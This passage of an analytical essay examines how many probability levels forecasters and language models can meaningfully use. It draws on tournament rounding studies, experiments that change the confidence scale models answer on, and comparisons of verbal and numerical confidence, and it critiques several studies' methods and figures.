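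The official list mainly hurts forecasts in its wider bins. It rounds a forecast of 79% to 67.5%, while equal bins round it to 78.6%. Friedman and colleagues note that a majority of forecasts did worse with the official list than with equal bins, even though the official list's average loss was smaller. That smaller average loss did not extend to untrained people working alone, whose mean loss was 0.5% with either set of bins and whose median loss was slightly lower with equal bins.

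The next table shows how much rounding to seven equal bins worsened superforecasters' scores in each part of the probability scale. A minus sign means rounding improved the score. The two ends of the scale share a row because a 5% forecast that something will happen is also a 95% forecast that it won't.

| Original forecast | All, mean | All, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
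|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale, but by far the most at the ends. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the median question. The improvement was larger under the log score, at 7.5% for the median and 1.1% on average. Many of these forecasters were evidently overconfident, and rounding partly corrected for this.

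It also qualifies a comment by Friedman in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, an article by the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities. He said that forecasters gained most from precision "when describing very small probabilities" and could reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% chance. The gain at the ends of the probability scale is clear for superforecasters but doubtful for everyone else. The comparison with seven equal bins shows that superforecasters' low figures were better than 7.1%, but it can't show that anyone distinguishes 2% from 5%, because it turns both into 7.1%.

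### The smallest number of bins

Friedman and colleagues also tried to find how many bins are enough. They rounded each question's forecasts to two equal bins, then three, and so on, until the median loss was no longer statistically greater than zero. The number of bins needed averaged 6.1 across 375 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and was above seven on 42% of them.

Applied to each person's forecasts, the same procedure gave the average superforecaster a threshold of 11.3 bins. In the paper's simplest statistical model, a man with an average Brier score who was not a superforecaster had a threshold of about 3.6. If the bins are equal in width, each is about 9 percentage points wide at a threshold of 11.3 and about 28 points wide at 3.6. So even the superforecasters' result falls well short of showing that single percentage points carry information.

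The threshold is the point at which the loss from rounding becomes undetectable, and it depends on the amount of data as well as the forecaster's skill. The results therefore don't show that superforecasters have eleven levels of confidence and other people have three or four. With a short enough record, even a forecaster who knew every probability exactly would appear to have only a few levels. By the earlier sample-size formula, it would take about 1,000 independent questions to detect the loss from rounding this forecaster's probabilities to four bins, and about 4,000 to detect the loss from eight.

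The same effect appears in the tournament data. People who had answered more questions had higher thresholds, by about 1.1 bins for each standard deviation. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this came from experience and how much from a loss being easier to detect with more data.

Another reason to distrust the exact number is that losses don't fall smoothly as the number of bins rises. They also depend on whether the midpoints happen to match the figures people like to use. A forecast of 50% stays unchanged with three bins, but with four it lies on a boundary and moves to 37.5% or 62.5%. Since the procedure stops at the first number of bins that passes, a chance match can end it early. The thresholds are best read as rough lower limits on how many values were useful.

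### Who gained from precision

Accuracy was the strongest predictor of a high threshold, apart from being a superforecaster. In the fullest model, a Brier score one standard deviation better than average was associated with 1.7 more bins. A good Brier score doesn't by definition guarantee a high threshold. Someone could earn one by separating likely events from unlikely ones very well, yet be unable to tell which of two likely events was likelier, and so lose little from coarse bins.

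An hour of training in probability, covering topics such as base rates and common biases, was associated with about 0.65 more bins, and working in a team with about 0.5 more. The project assigned both at random, which makes it more plausible that they caused the differences. Forecasters can apparently make their judgements more precise without much instruction.

Adding education, numeracy and four measures of reasoning and cognitive style to the model increased the share of variation it explained by only 0.002. Friedman and colleagues take this as evidence that precision isn't limited to people who are good with numbers. But their model already accounted for each person's accuracy, so it shows only that these traits add little when people are equally accurate. The traits may still affect precision by making people more accurate, since Mellers and colleagues report that the project's better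 forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and numeracy.

Friedman and colleagues also measured how often each person gave a figure that wasn't a multiple of ten. This didn't significantly predict a higher threshold either, once they controlled for accuracy and the other factors. Writing 68% instead of 70% is therefore poor evidence that a person can tell the two apart.

### The figures forecasters chose

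People in the tournament could enter any whole percentage, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. Mellers and colleagues counted how many different values each person used in a year. The average was 22 in the second year of the tournament and 30 in each of the next two, compared with a maximum of 21 for someone using only multiples of five. In the second year, more than half of forecasters used percentages that weren't multiples of five in fewer than a tenth of their forecasts.

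A typical forecaster used 20 to 30 values but had a threshold of about four bins. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the count of values rises with every unusual figure a person tries, while the threshold is limited by the amount of data. Even so, the gap shows why the number of values a forecaster uses is a bad guide to how many are informative.

Professionals outside the tournament used even coarser figures. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* covers forecasts by the scientists who lead medical trials. Between 94% and 98% of their figures were divisible by five, apart from a few simple fractions and near-certainties. Finer steps would have helped them little, because they gave their trials an average 72% chance of finishing on time and only 13% did. That 59-point gap adds at least 0.35 to the Brier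 score, over 1,000 times as much as rounding to the nearest five points would add if forecasts were calibrated and evenly spread.

The best-known claim about single percentage points is in Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, quoted by Econlib (2015). The book reports that people who forecast in multiples of ten were less accurate on average than those who used multiples of five, who were less accurate than those who used single points. It also reports that superforecasters lost accuracy when Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest five points, while regular forecasters lost little when theirs were rounded to the nearest 20.

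The first part of this is a correlation between people, and careful forecasters may use finer figures while also doing many other things that make them accurate. Econlib introduces it as a finding that "could easily reverse if widely known", since anyone can add digits to imitate a good forecaster. The second part is better evidence because it compares the same forecasts before and after rounding, but it is a stronger claim than the researchers reported elsewhere.

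Mellers and others published the rounding test in a 2015 paper on superforecasters. They rounded forecasts to the nearest 5, 10 and 33 points, and reported a significant loss of accuracy for superforecasters starting at 10 points and for other forecasters only at 33. In the 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues also mention losses only at 10 and 33 points, and conclude that superforecasters could reliably make at least 12 distinctions, which is close to the average threshold of 11.3 bins.

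Rounding to the nearest five points may well have made superforecasters' forecasts less accurate too, but by too little for a study of this size to detect. Still, the published tests support steps of about 10 points much more firmly than steps of five, and none of them isolates the effect of one-point steps.

Checking calibration at each percentage point runs into the same shortage of data. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* measured how well a crowd's forecasts of disease-related events matched what happened. The calibration penalty was 0.0043 when the researchers grouped forecasts by single points and 0.0015 when they used five-point intervals. The square roots of these penalties give typical gaps of about 6.6 and 3.9 percentage points between the stated and observed frequencies.

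The forecasts were the same, so the larger gap comes from dividing them into smaller groups. Some of the gap is chance, because each group covers fewer questions, and some may be real errors that cancel out when neighbouring figures are combined. Either way, the typical gap of 6.6 points at each figure is too large to read a one-point difference from such a record.

### Adding noise instead of rounding

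The writer who invented Omar, the hypothetical forecaster with five decimal places, has argued that rounding is the wrong test. In small datasets, rounding makes scores jump up and down because it moves some forecasts towards the right answer by luck. Very coarse rounding also improves forecasts that are worse than chance, because it moves everything to 50%. The writer proposes instead adding random noise to the forecasts and measuring how much it takes to worsen the score. On this view, if a small amount noticeably worsens the score, the forecasts were precise.

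This test converts each forecast to log-odds and adds random noise, equally likely to be positive or negative, over a range that widens until the average log score is worse by 0.01. In natural-log units, the range reached 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.19 for the forecasting site Metaculus, and 1.32 for PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. Metaculus had the smallest range, so its forecasts were the most precise by this measure.

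These amounts of noise are large. A range of 1.19 can move a 50% forecast anywhere from 36% to 64%. The amounts also depend on choosing 0.01 as the loss that matters, a choice the writer admits is arbitrary.

A deeper problem is that the test's result doesn't depend on whether the forecasts were any good. Suppose a forecast of 70% is moved up or down by 0.5 in log-odds, with equal probability, to 79% or 59%. If the event happens, the average log score worsens from 0.357 to 0.383. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 1.204 to 1.230. The loss is 0.026 either way. For any forecast and any symmetrical noise, the average loss is the same whether or not the event happens. Reversing every outcome in the Metaculus data would therefore turn good forecasts into terrible ones but leave the measured "precision" at 1.19.

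The test measures how close the forecasts are to 50%, where a given shift in log-odds worsens the score most. The Metaculus result means that its forecasts were less extreme on average, and doesn't show how many of their digits were informative. Adding noise to percentages and using the Brier score has the same flaw.

A commenter on the analysis defended rounding, arguing that a test can be valid even if coarser figures improve bad forecasts. That is right, and it is why rounding can reveal whether digits are informative. Its effect on the score depends on how outcomes vary with the forecasts within each bin. The jumps in small datasets are a reason to collect more data.

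An earlier test rounded Metaculus forecasts in steps of odds. The site publishes a plain community forecast and used to publish another that gave more weight to users with good records. Judging by a chart, the weighted forecast began to score worse at roughly half the step size at which the community forecast did. This fits the tournament's finding that better forecasts lose more from coarsening, but a chart reading is weak evidence.

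### Limits of the tournament evidence

The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were unusual volunteers. Of those Friedman and colleagues studied, 83% were men, 57% had postgraduate training, and all were willing to make at least 25 forecasts in a year. Professional analysts might do better because they have more training and spend longer on each question, or worse because they can't choose which questions to answer.

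The questions were also short-term, with forecasts made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision extended beyond the easiest cases. Friedman and colleagues excluded 109,240 forecasts that were within five points of certainty and made in a question's last two weeks, then divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon and found broadly similar results in each. The region and topic of a question also made little difference. These findings don't show what happens over several years, when there is more time for unexpected events.

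All the questions were about future events, but many questions people ask an AI system or an intelligence agency already have an answer. In 2011, for example, President Obama's advisers estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. According to the draft by Friedman and colleagues, the estimates ranged from 35% to 95%, and Obama wondered whether such figures "disguised uncertainty". Because the advisers differed by as much as 60 points, rounding any one estimate to the nearest ten would hardly have mattered. Friedman and colleagues expect people to be more precise about present facts than about the future, because the future adds its own uncertainty, but they had no data to test this.

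Finally, every forecaster answered in percentages, which were rounded afterwards. Friedman and colleagues didn't have a separate group answer in phrases. They argue that this matters little, because an analyst has to decide roughly where a judgement lies on the scale before choosing a phrase for it. If so, rounding a percentage is a fair substitute for asking for a phrase. But someone with only seven options might think less hard about the choice, or might use the extreme options less often than their percentages would imply. Rounding afterwards measures how much information is lost from the percentages people gave, but can't detect whether having fewer options would change their judgements.

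## Experiments that change the numerical scale a model answers on

Any effect of a shorter scale on the answers is easier to test for in a language model than in people, because a researcher can ask the model the same questions again on a different scale. Dai (2026) did this in *Rescaling Confidence* with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded.

The model answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). After each answer, it had to state its confidence as a whole number on a given scale. On every scale, the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty.

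### Clustering on round numbers

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 28 |
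| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 15 |

Clustering on round numbers does little harm in itself, since rounding to multiples of five adds only about 0.0002 to the Brier score. Overconfidence was a bigger problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of its answers but got only 79% of those right. Saying 100 instead of 79 adds 0.044 to the Brier score on those answers, about 200 times as much as rounding adds.

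Other studies have found similar clustering. Qwen3-32B, as described earlier, used only eight values on a set of film reviews. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, had two older models rate their confidence in each word of a translation from 0 to 1. The models could use any number of decimal places, but every rating was a multiple of 0.1. Multiples of 0.2 made up 97% of Aya 23's ratings but only about half of Llama 3 70B's, so Llama had no strong preference between odd and even tenths.

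Shortening the scale doesn't guarantee that a model will use all of it. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked three models to classify sentences and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. On at least one of the three tasks, Mistral Medium used essentially two of the five points.

### Shorter scales, raised minimums and odd ranges

Dai tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and compared them by metacognitive efficiency. This measure from psychology is meant to separate how well a model judges its own answers from how well it answers.

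The standard version applies to tasks with two answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The quantity d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of sentence apart, in standard deviations of its noisy evidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it has been lost.

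Dividing by d′ matters because a model that is better at a task is usually also better at spotting its own mistakes. On a task of detecting a missing "the", Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. The differences between the three efficiency ratios were too small to be conclusive.

The next table shows Dai's efficiency ratios for four of the models, along with the average for all six and a seventh, smaller one.

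| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLaMA-4-Maverick | Qwen3-30B | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, and the improvement over the 0–100 scale was statistically significant each time. Calibration error also fell, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.11 to 0.08 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Dai recommends the 0–20 scale as an alternative to the usual one.

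Even at face value, the gain is small. Average meta-d′ rose from 1.51 to 1.59, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.01 in AUROC if confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal distributions of equal spread.

Each step on the 0–20 scale is worth five percentage points, so the scale offers the same multiples of five that models already favour on the 0–100 scale. Any improvement from using it must therefore have come from changing which of those values the models chose, not from allowing finer distinctions.

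Dai also raised the bottom of the scale while keeping 100 at the top. A minimum of 20 made little difference, but a minimum of 60 reduced GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-235B's from 0.78 to 0.55. The models didn't spread their answers over the new range. On the 60–100 scale, the central 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered about three points.

Finally, Dai tried ranges with unusual endpoints, such as 0–73, 14–86 and 3–38. On the 3–38 scale, only 19% of the whole numbers are multiples of five, yet they made up 58% to 68% of answers, depending on the model. Between 9% (GPT-5.2) and 21% (Qwen3-30B) of answers also fell well outside the range. The scale only partly determined the models' answers, some of which would have been normal on a different scale.

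### Whether the cut-offs explain the result

To calculate meta-d′, Dai converts every scale to run from 0 to 1, then counts an answer as "high confidence" if its stated confidence is above a fixed cut-off. The measure compares the share of right answers above the cut-off with the share of wrong answers above it. Dai used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95, which fall in different places on different scales.

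| Scale | "High confidence" with a cut-off of 0.9 | "High confidence" with a cut-off of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 only | 5 only |
| 0–10 | 10 only | 10 only |
| 0–20 | 19 and 20 | 20 only |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

On the two shortest scales, only absolute certainty counts as high confidence. This can make a short scale look worse even if the model's judgement hasn't changed. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in 400 answers, of which 95% are right; 95% confidence in another 400, of which 85% are right; and 80% confidence in 200, of which half are right. On the 0–100 scale with a cut-off of 0.9, the first two groups count as high confidence and the measure is about 1.31. If the model writes 9 for the middle group on the 0–10 scale, only the first group counts and the measure falls to 1.13. This 0.18 drop is larger than the average gap of 0.14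 that Dai found between the 0–20 and 0–10 scales.

This problem affects the comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 less. With either cut-off, a model that only rescaled its answers, writing 19 instead of 95 and 18 instead of 90, would get the same score on both scales. But the models seem to have changed their answers more than that. On MMLU, 94% of GPT-5.2's figures on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, which correspond to whole numbers on the 0–20 scale. On the 0–20 scale, only 61% of its figures were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20.

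If answers move to different values, the cut-off divides them at a different point, and this can change meta-d′ by itself. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured the confidence of four small models from their token probabilities. For Mistral's model, the spread of confidence among wrong answers was 0.78 times the spread among right ones. With spreads that unequal, moving the cut-off so that 20% of wrong answers lie above it instead of 50% raises a single-cut-off measure by about 0.19, compared with the average gain of 0.08 that Dai attributes to the 0–20 scale. Token probabilities may behave differently from stated confidence, but a shifted cut-off could produce a gain as large as Dai's.

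The experiment with raised minimums has the same weakness. On a scale from 60 to 100, an answer of 95 converts to 0.875. If a model kept writing 95, those answers would fall below the 0.9 cut-off and count as low confidence instead of high, even if the model told right answers from wrong ones as well as before. On the usual scale, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B both gave 95 more often than any other number.

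Meta-d′ was slightly higher on the 0–100 scale than on the 0–50 scale for four of the seven models. This also fits poorly with the idea that the 0–20 scale did better because long scales confuse models, since 0–50 should then do better than 0–100. One possible reason for the result is that multiples of five on the 0–50 scale are ten percentage points apart, so a model that favors them has no preferred number between 90% and 100%.

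AUROC would avoid the problem because it compares the order of all the confidence figures and needs no cut-off. Dai instead compares scale lengths using meta-d′ and calibration error.

The calibration result is weaker still, because about nine tenths of the apparent gain in the two models Dai rechecked came from how the answers were grouped. Dai first used ten bins of equal width, and moving from 0–100 to 0–20 reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054. With bins holding equal numbers of answers, the error fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the same change in binning shrank the improvement from 0.033 to 0.003.

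### Whether the ratio measures efficiency

None of the three tests suits the standard meta-d′ measure. Cacioli explains that the measure needs a decision between two alternatives, which supplies d′, and a rating of confidence in that decision. MMLU offers four options, GSM8K asks for a number, and TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions don't offer a choice between two fixed categories either. If a researcher treats "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives instead, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Cacioli used that method in an earlier version of the paper and dropped it.

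Dai's ratios aren't all close to 1, so d′ must have come from somewhere else. Dividing the reported meta-d′ by the ratio gives a d′ between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models on the 0–100 scale, even though their reported accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. On an unbiased two-choice task, those accuracies correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 and 1.8. The ratio is meant to adjust for how well each model answers, but here it is in effect every model's meta-d′ divided by roughly 2.

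The implied d′ also changes between scales when it shouldn't. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it falls from about 2.01 on the 0–100 scale to 1.94 on the 0–20 scale, though the model's accuracy hardly changes. That fall accounts for nearly half of the rise in the model's ratio from 0.82 to 0.89.

### Figures that conflict with one another

Some of the study's figures contradict each other, including those for entropy, which measures how varied a set of answers is. Entropy is 0 bits if every answer is the same, 1 bit if the answers are split evenly between two values, and 6.66 bits if they are spread evenly across all 101. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 41% of MMLU questions, and its three most common values made up 83% of its answers. Those shares imply an entropy of at least 1.9 bits, but Dai reports 1.48.

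The reported entropy is too low for all six models on all three tests. A mistaken unit would explain only some of these cases. If the entropies were calculated with natural logarithms, GPT-5.2's 1.48 would equal 2.14 bits, which is possible, but Qwen3-235B's 1.15 on MMLU would equal 1.66 bits, still below the minimum of 1.76.

A more serious problem is that the reported AUROC figures are higher than the accuracy and confidence figures allow. On GSM8K, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 69% of its answers a confidence of 100, and 79% of those were right, compared with 75% of all its answers. So 58% of its wrong answers had the highest possible confidence. Even if the model ranked its remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC couldn't exceed 0.63. The same calculation gives maximums of 0.58 on MMLU and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, for an average of 0.62, but Dai reports an average of 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the highest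 possible average is 0.69, but Dai reports 0.74.

Other results are more regular than real data should be. For each of the six models, accuracy at its most common confidence value falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. Those differences have standard errors of about two to three points, so chance alone should have made them vary between models. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 lowers the efficiency ratio by exactly 0.02 for every model. On MMLU, the advantage of the 0–20 scale also stays the same at three levels of randomness in the models' output, at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

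There are also reasons to doubt the reported accuracy figures. Qwen3-30B's reported average is 68%, but its results on the three tests average 64%. The GSM8K scores range from 62% to 78%, with GPT-5.2 the highest. These scores seem low for school math problems, since OpenAI reported 92% for the much older GPT-4 in 2023.

The cause of these conflicts is unclear, and some may be errors in preparing the tables. Dai's project page provides the paper, its source files and its figures, but the paper doesn't mention releasing the models' individual answers, which others would need to recalculate the results. The exact percentages in the clustering table deserve caution for the same reason. Researchers have found clustering with other models and tasks, but the claim that 0–20 is the best scale depends on this study.

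### Other tests of scale length

The closest thing to a replication is Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which asked models for probabilities that have an exact right answer. For example, suppose 10% of people have a condition, and a test gives a positive result for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive then has a 50% chance of having the condition. The error is the distance between the model's figure and the correct one, so measuring it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

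In an exploratory round, the models answered on scales from 0 to 7, 13, 15, 23 or 100, with decimals allowed. Qwen3-8B did better on the 0–7 scale than on 0–100, with an average error of 21 points compared with 33. But Gemma 4 did best on 0–100, with an error of 6 points compared with 11 to 16 on the other scales. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, had an error below half a point on every scale. On a second kind of problem, which involved combining the success rates of two groups, all five models did best on 0–100.

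Jhang then ran a larger test of four models, using a plan published in advance. Replacing the 0–100 scale with 0–13 or 0–15 increased the average error by about 7 points when the problem gave information in percentages. When the problem used frequencies, such as 10 people in 100, the increases were 8 and 12 points.

When the problem contained percentages, 31% of responses on the 0–100 scale repeated a number from it, compared with about 1% on the shorter scales. But answers on the shorter scales were less accurate, so a scale that makes a model's figures more varied doesn't necessarily make them more informative.

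Jhang's result counts against the idea that short scales generally help, but it leaves open whether a 0–20 scale does, because the study didn't test one. Some of the extra error may come from awkward arithmetic, since 65% converts to exactly 13 on a 0–20 scale but to 8.45 on a 0–13 scale. The task was also different, because the models were estimating the probability of an event, not judging their own answers.

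In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), changing the answer format had little effect on five models whose stated confidence was far above their accuracy. All five remained overconfident when a differently worded question asked for a percentage, and for four of them the measures changed by less than 0.10.

Dai summarises psychological research on the same design question, including a 2000 study by Preston and Colman, as finding that five to seven categories work best for human respondents. Those studies judge a scale by how reliable and valid people's ratings are, not by how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the forecasting tournament's thresholds of about 11 bins for superforecasters and four for other people are a better comparison. Dai attributes the contrast between 5–7 categories for people and 21 for models to differences in how they produce answers.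 But the figure of 21 depends on the disputed peak at 0–20, so there may be no such contrast to explain.

### Why models choose round numbers

Dai attributes the clustering to the text models learn from, where round numbers are common, so a model tends to write them whatever its confidence. To support this, Dai looked at two models' token probabilities when they wrote their confidence. Multiples of five received 92% to 94% of the probability on the leading tokens on the 0–100 scale, and 67% to 70% on the 0–20 scale. These shares closely tracked how often the models wrote multiples of five.

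That is weak evidence for the explanation, because a model writes tokens to which it assigns high probability. The token probabilities and the written figures therefore reflect the same habit, and neither shows where it came from. Dai didn't measure how often the numbers appear in training text.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number between 1 and an upper limit, and calculated the probability of every possible answer. The study included base models, which are trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. If models favored common numbers over others whenever they wrote an integer, they should favor round numbers in this task too.

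With an upper limit of 100, neither the base models nor the tuned models favored multiples of ten. The base models gave them about 92% of the probability that an even spread would, and the tuned models almost never chose them. The tuned models also gave other multiples of five only 16% of their even share and avoided both ends of the range. In contrast, when Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B stated their confidence, they answered 100 more often than any other number.

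Models' preference for round numbers therefore depends on what the number is for. A tuned model may have learned that a "random" number should look irregular and that a confidence figure should look like 90 or 95. This dependence on purpose rules out the simplest version of Dai's account but leaves a narrower one, in which the relevant text is text where people state how sure they are.

People use round numbers in that kind of text, as the Good Judgment Project's forecasters did. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that speakers round both when they don't know the exact value and when the listener doesn't need it. A model that imitates them will write "90%" where they would, even if it could give a more precise figure. Some researchers who use models to forecast try to counter this by telling the models to avoid round numbers.

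Ansari's results also suggest that instruction tuning is one reason models use so few values, though not why those values are round. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari could compare, the tuned version chose numbers less evenly. In the most extreme case, the base version of Gemma 3 4B spread its choices fairly evenly between 1 and 30, while the tuned version chose 17 with a probability of almost 100%. The number that tuned versions chose most often differed between models, and the base version's choices didn't predict it.

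If tuning has a similar effect on confidence, it could push a model towards one or two figures even when its underlying certainty varies more. Comparing the stated confidence of base and tuned versions of the same model would test this directly, but neither Dai nor Ansari did so. The randomness setting is a smaller part of the explanation. Dai's main experiments always took the model's most probable answer, which hides any close alternatives. When Dai instead sampled GPT-5.2's answers according to their probabilities, the share of multiples of five on MMLU fell only from 94% to 88%.

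## Comparisons of confidence words and confidence numbers in models

Asking a model for a phrase instead of a percentage also gives it fewer confidence levels to choose from, but researchers can't score a phrase until it has a numerical value. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three common ways to supply one. Researchers can use the values people give the phrase, learn values from questions with known answers, or have another language model interpret the phrase in context. This choice can change whether phrases or percentages look better calibrated, even if the model's replies stay the same.

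### The early experiments

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Each training example paired an answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. One version learned to give this accuracy as a whole percentage, and the other learned to give it as one of five categories, each 20 percentage points wide. The researchers then tested both on unfamiliar types of problem, including questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

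| Training problems | Test problems | Brier score: percentages | Brier score: five categories | Calibration error: percentages | Calibration error: five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction | Several right answers | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.164 | 0.240 |
| Addition, subtraction | Multiplication, division | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.190 | 0.106 |
| Multiplication, division | Addition, subtraction | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.099 | 0.068 |
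| Multiplication, division | Several right answers | 0.363 | 0.305 | 0.407 | 0.302 |

The categories did better in three of the four tests, but this is little evidence about granularity. Rounding to five equal bins moves a forecast by at most 10 percentage points, so it can add at most 0.01 to a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score. Three of the four gaps are much larger than that, and they mostly reflect how well each version performed on unfamiliar problems.

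The experiment also provides little evidence about English words. Lin and colleagues first named the categories "lowest" to "highest", but arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better, so they used those throughout. They didn't report AUROC.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used real phrases and models without special training for the task. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, factual questions from three datasets. In one version, the model gave a probability with its answer, and in another it chose a phrase from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers gave each phrase the value that 123 people had assigned it in a social media survey, then tried replacing that value with the model's observed accuracy when it used the phrase.

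With the survey values, phrases had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 15 model-dataset pairs, and numbers in the other 7. With the fitted values, phrases had the lower error in 12. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the calibration error was 0.350 with numbers, 0.241 with phrases at their survey values, and 0.082 with phrases at their fitted values.

The second comparison favored the phrases, because only their scores made use of the model's past accuracy. Tian and colleagues also reported Brier scores after adjusting both formats for overconfidence or underconfidence. On those scores, numbers did better in seven pairings, phrases did better in seven, and one was a tie.

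The study measured discrimination by dropping the least confident answers first, plotting accuracy against the share of answers kept, and taking the area under the curve. Unlike AUROC, this area also rises when a model gets more questions right. In 11 of the 15 pairings, confidence numbers did better than confidence phrases assigned values from a survey, usually by less than 0.05.

### Ten phrases or a free choice of number

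A larger difference appears in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested mid-sized open models from four groups and compared versions that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. In one format, the models chose from ten ordered phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In another, they gave a probability such as 0.95. They answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 factual questions with a single clear meaning from NonambigQA.

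The table averages the results for four reasoning set-ups (R1-Distill-Qwen, GLM-Z1, EXAONE-Deep and Qwen3 in thinking mode) and four others (Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-4, EXAONE-3.5 and Qwen3 in non-thinking mode).

| Models and questions | Format | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, TriviaQA | Ten phrases | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning, TriviaQA | Numbers | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
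| Reasoning, NonambigQA | Ten phrases | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning, NonambigQA | Numbers | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Other, TriviaQA | Ten phrases | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Other, TriviaQA | Numbers | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Other, NonambigQA | Ten phrases | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Other, NonambigQA | Numbers | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

All four reasoning set-ups had a higher AUROC with numbers than with words on both sets of questions. Among the other set-ups, AUROC was higher with numbers for GLM-4 and Qwen3 but lower for Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5. A single comparison can easily be off by a few hundredths. When Yoon and colleagues redrew their sample of TriviaQA questions for two of the models, AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Gains in all eight reasoning comparisons are harder to attribute to chance, although the two sets of questions aren't independent tests of a model.

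The Brier score was still worse with numbers in all 16 comparisons, because the numbers were more overconfident. Part of the phrases' advantage comes from their lower maximum. "Almost certain" counts as 95%, the middle of the top class, while a model that writes a number can write 100%. Capping the numbers at 95% could have improved the average Brier score by at most 0.025 on TriviaQA and 0.046 on NonambigQA, even if every wrong answer had been given 100% confidence. The gaps between numbers and phrases were 0.029 and 0.075, so offering phrases must also have changed the models' answers in other ways.

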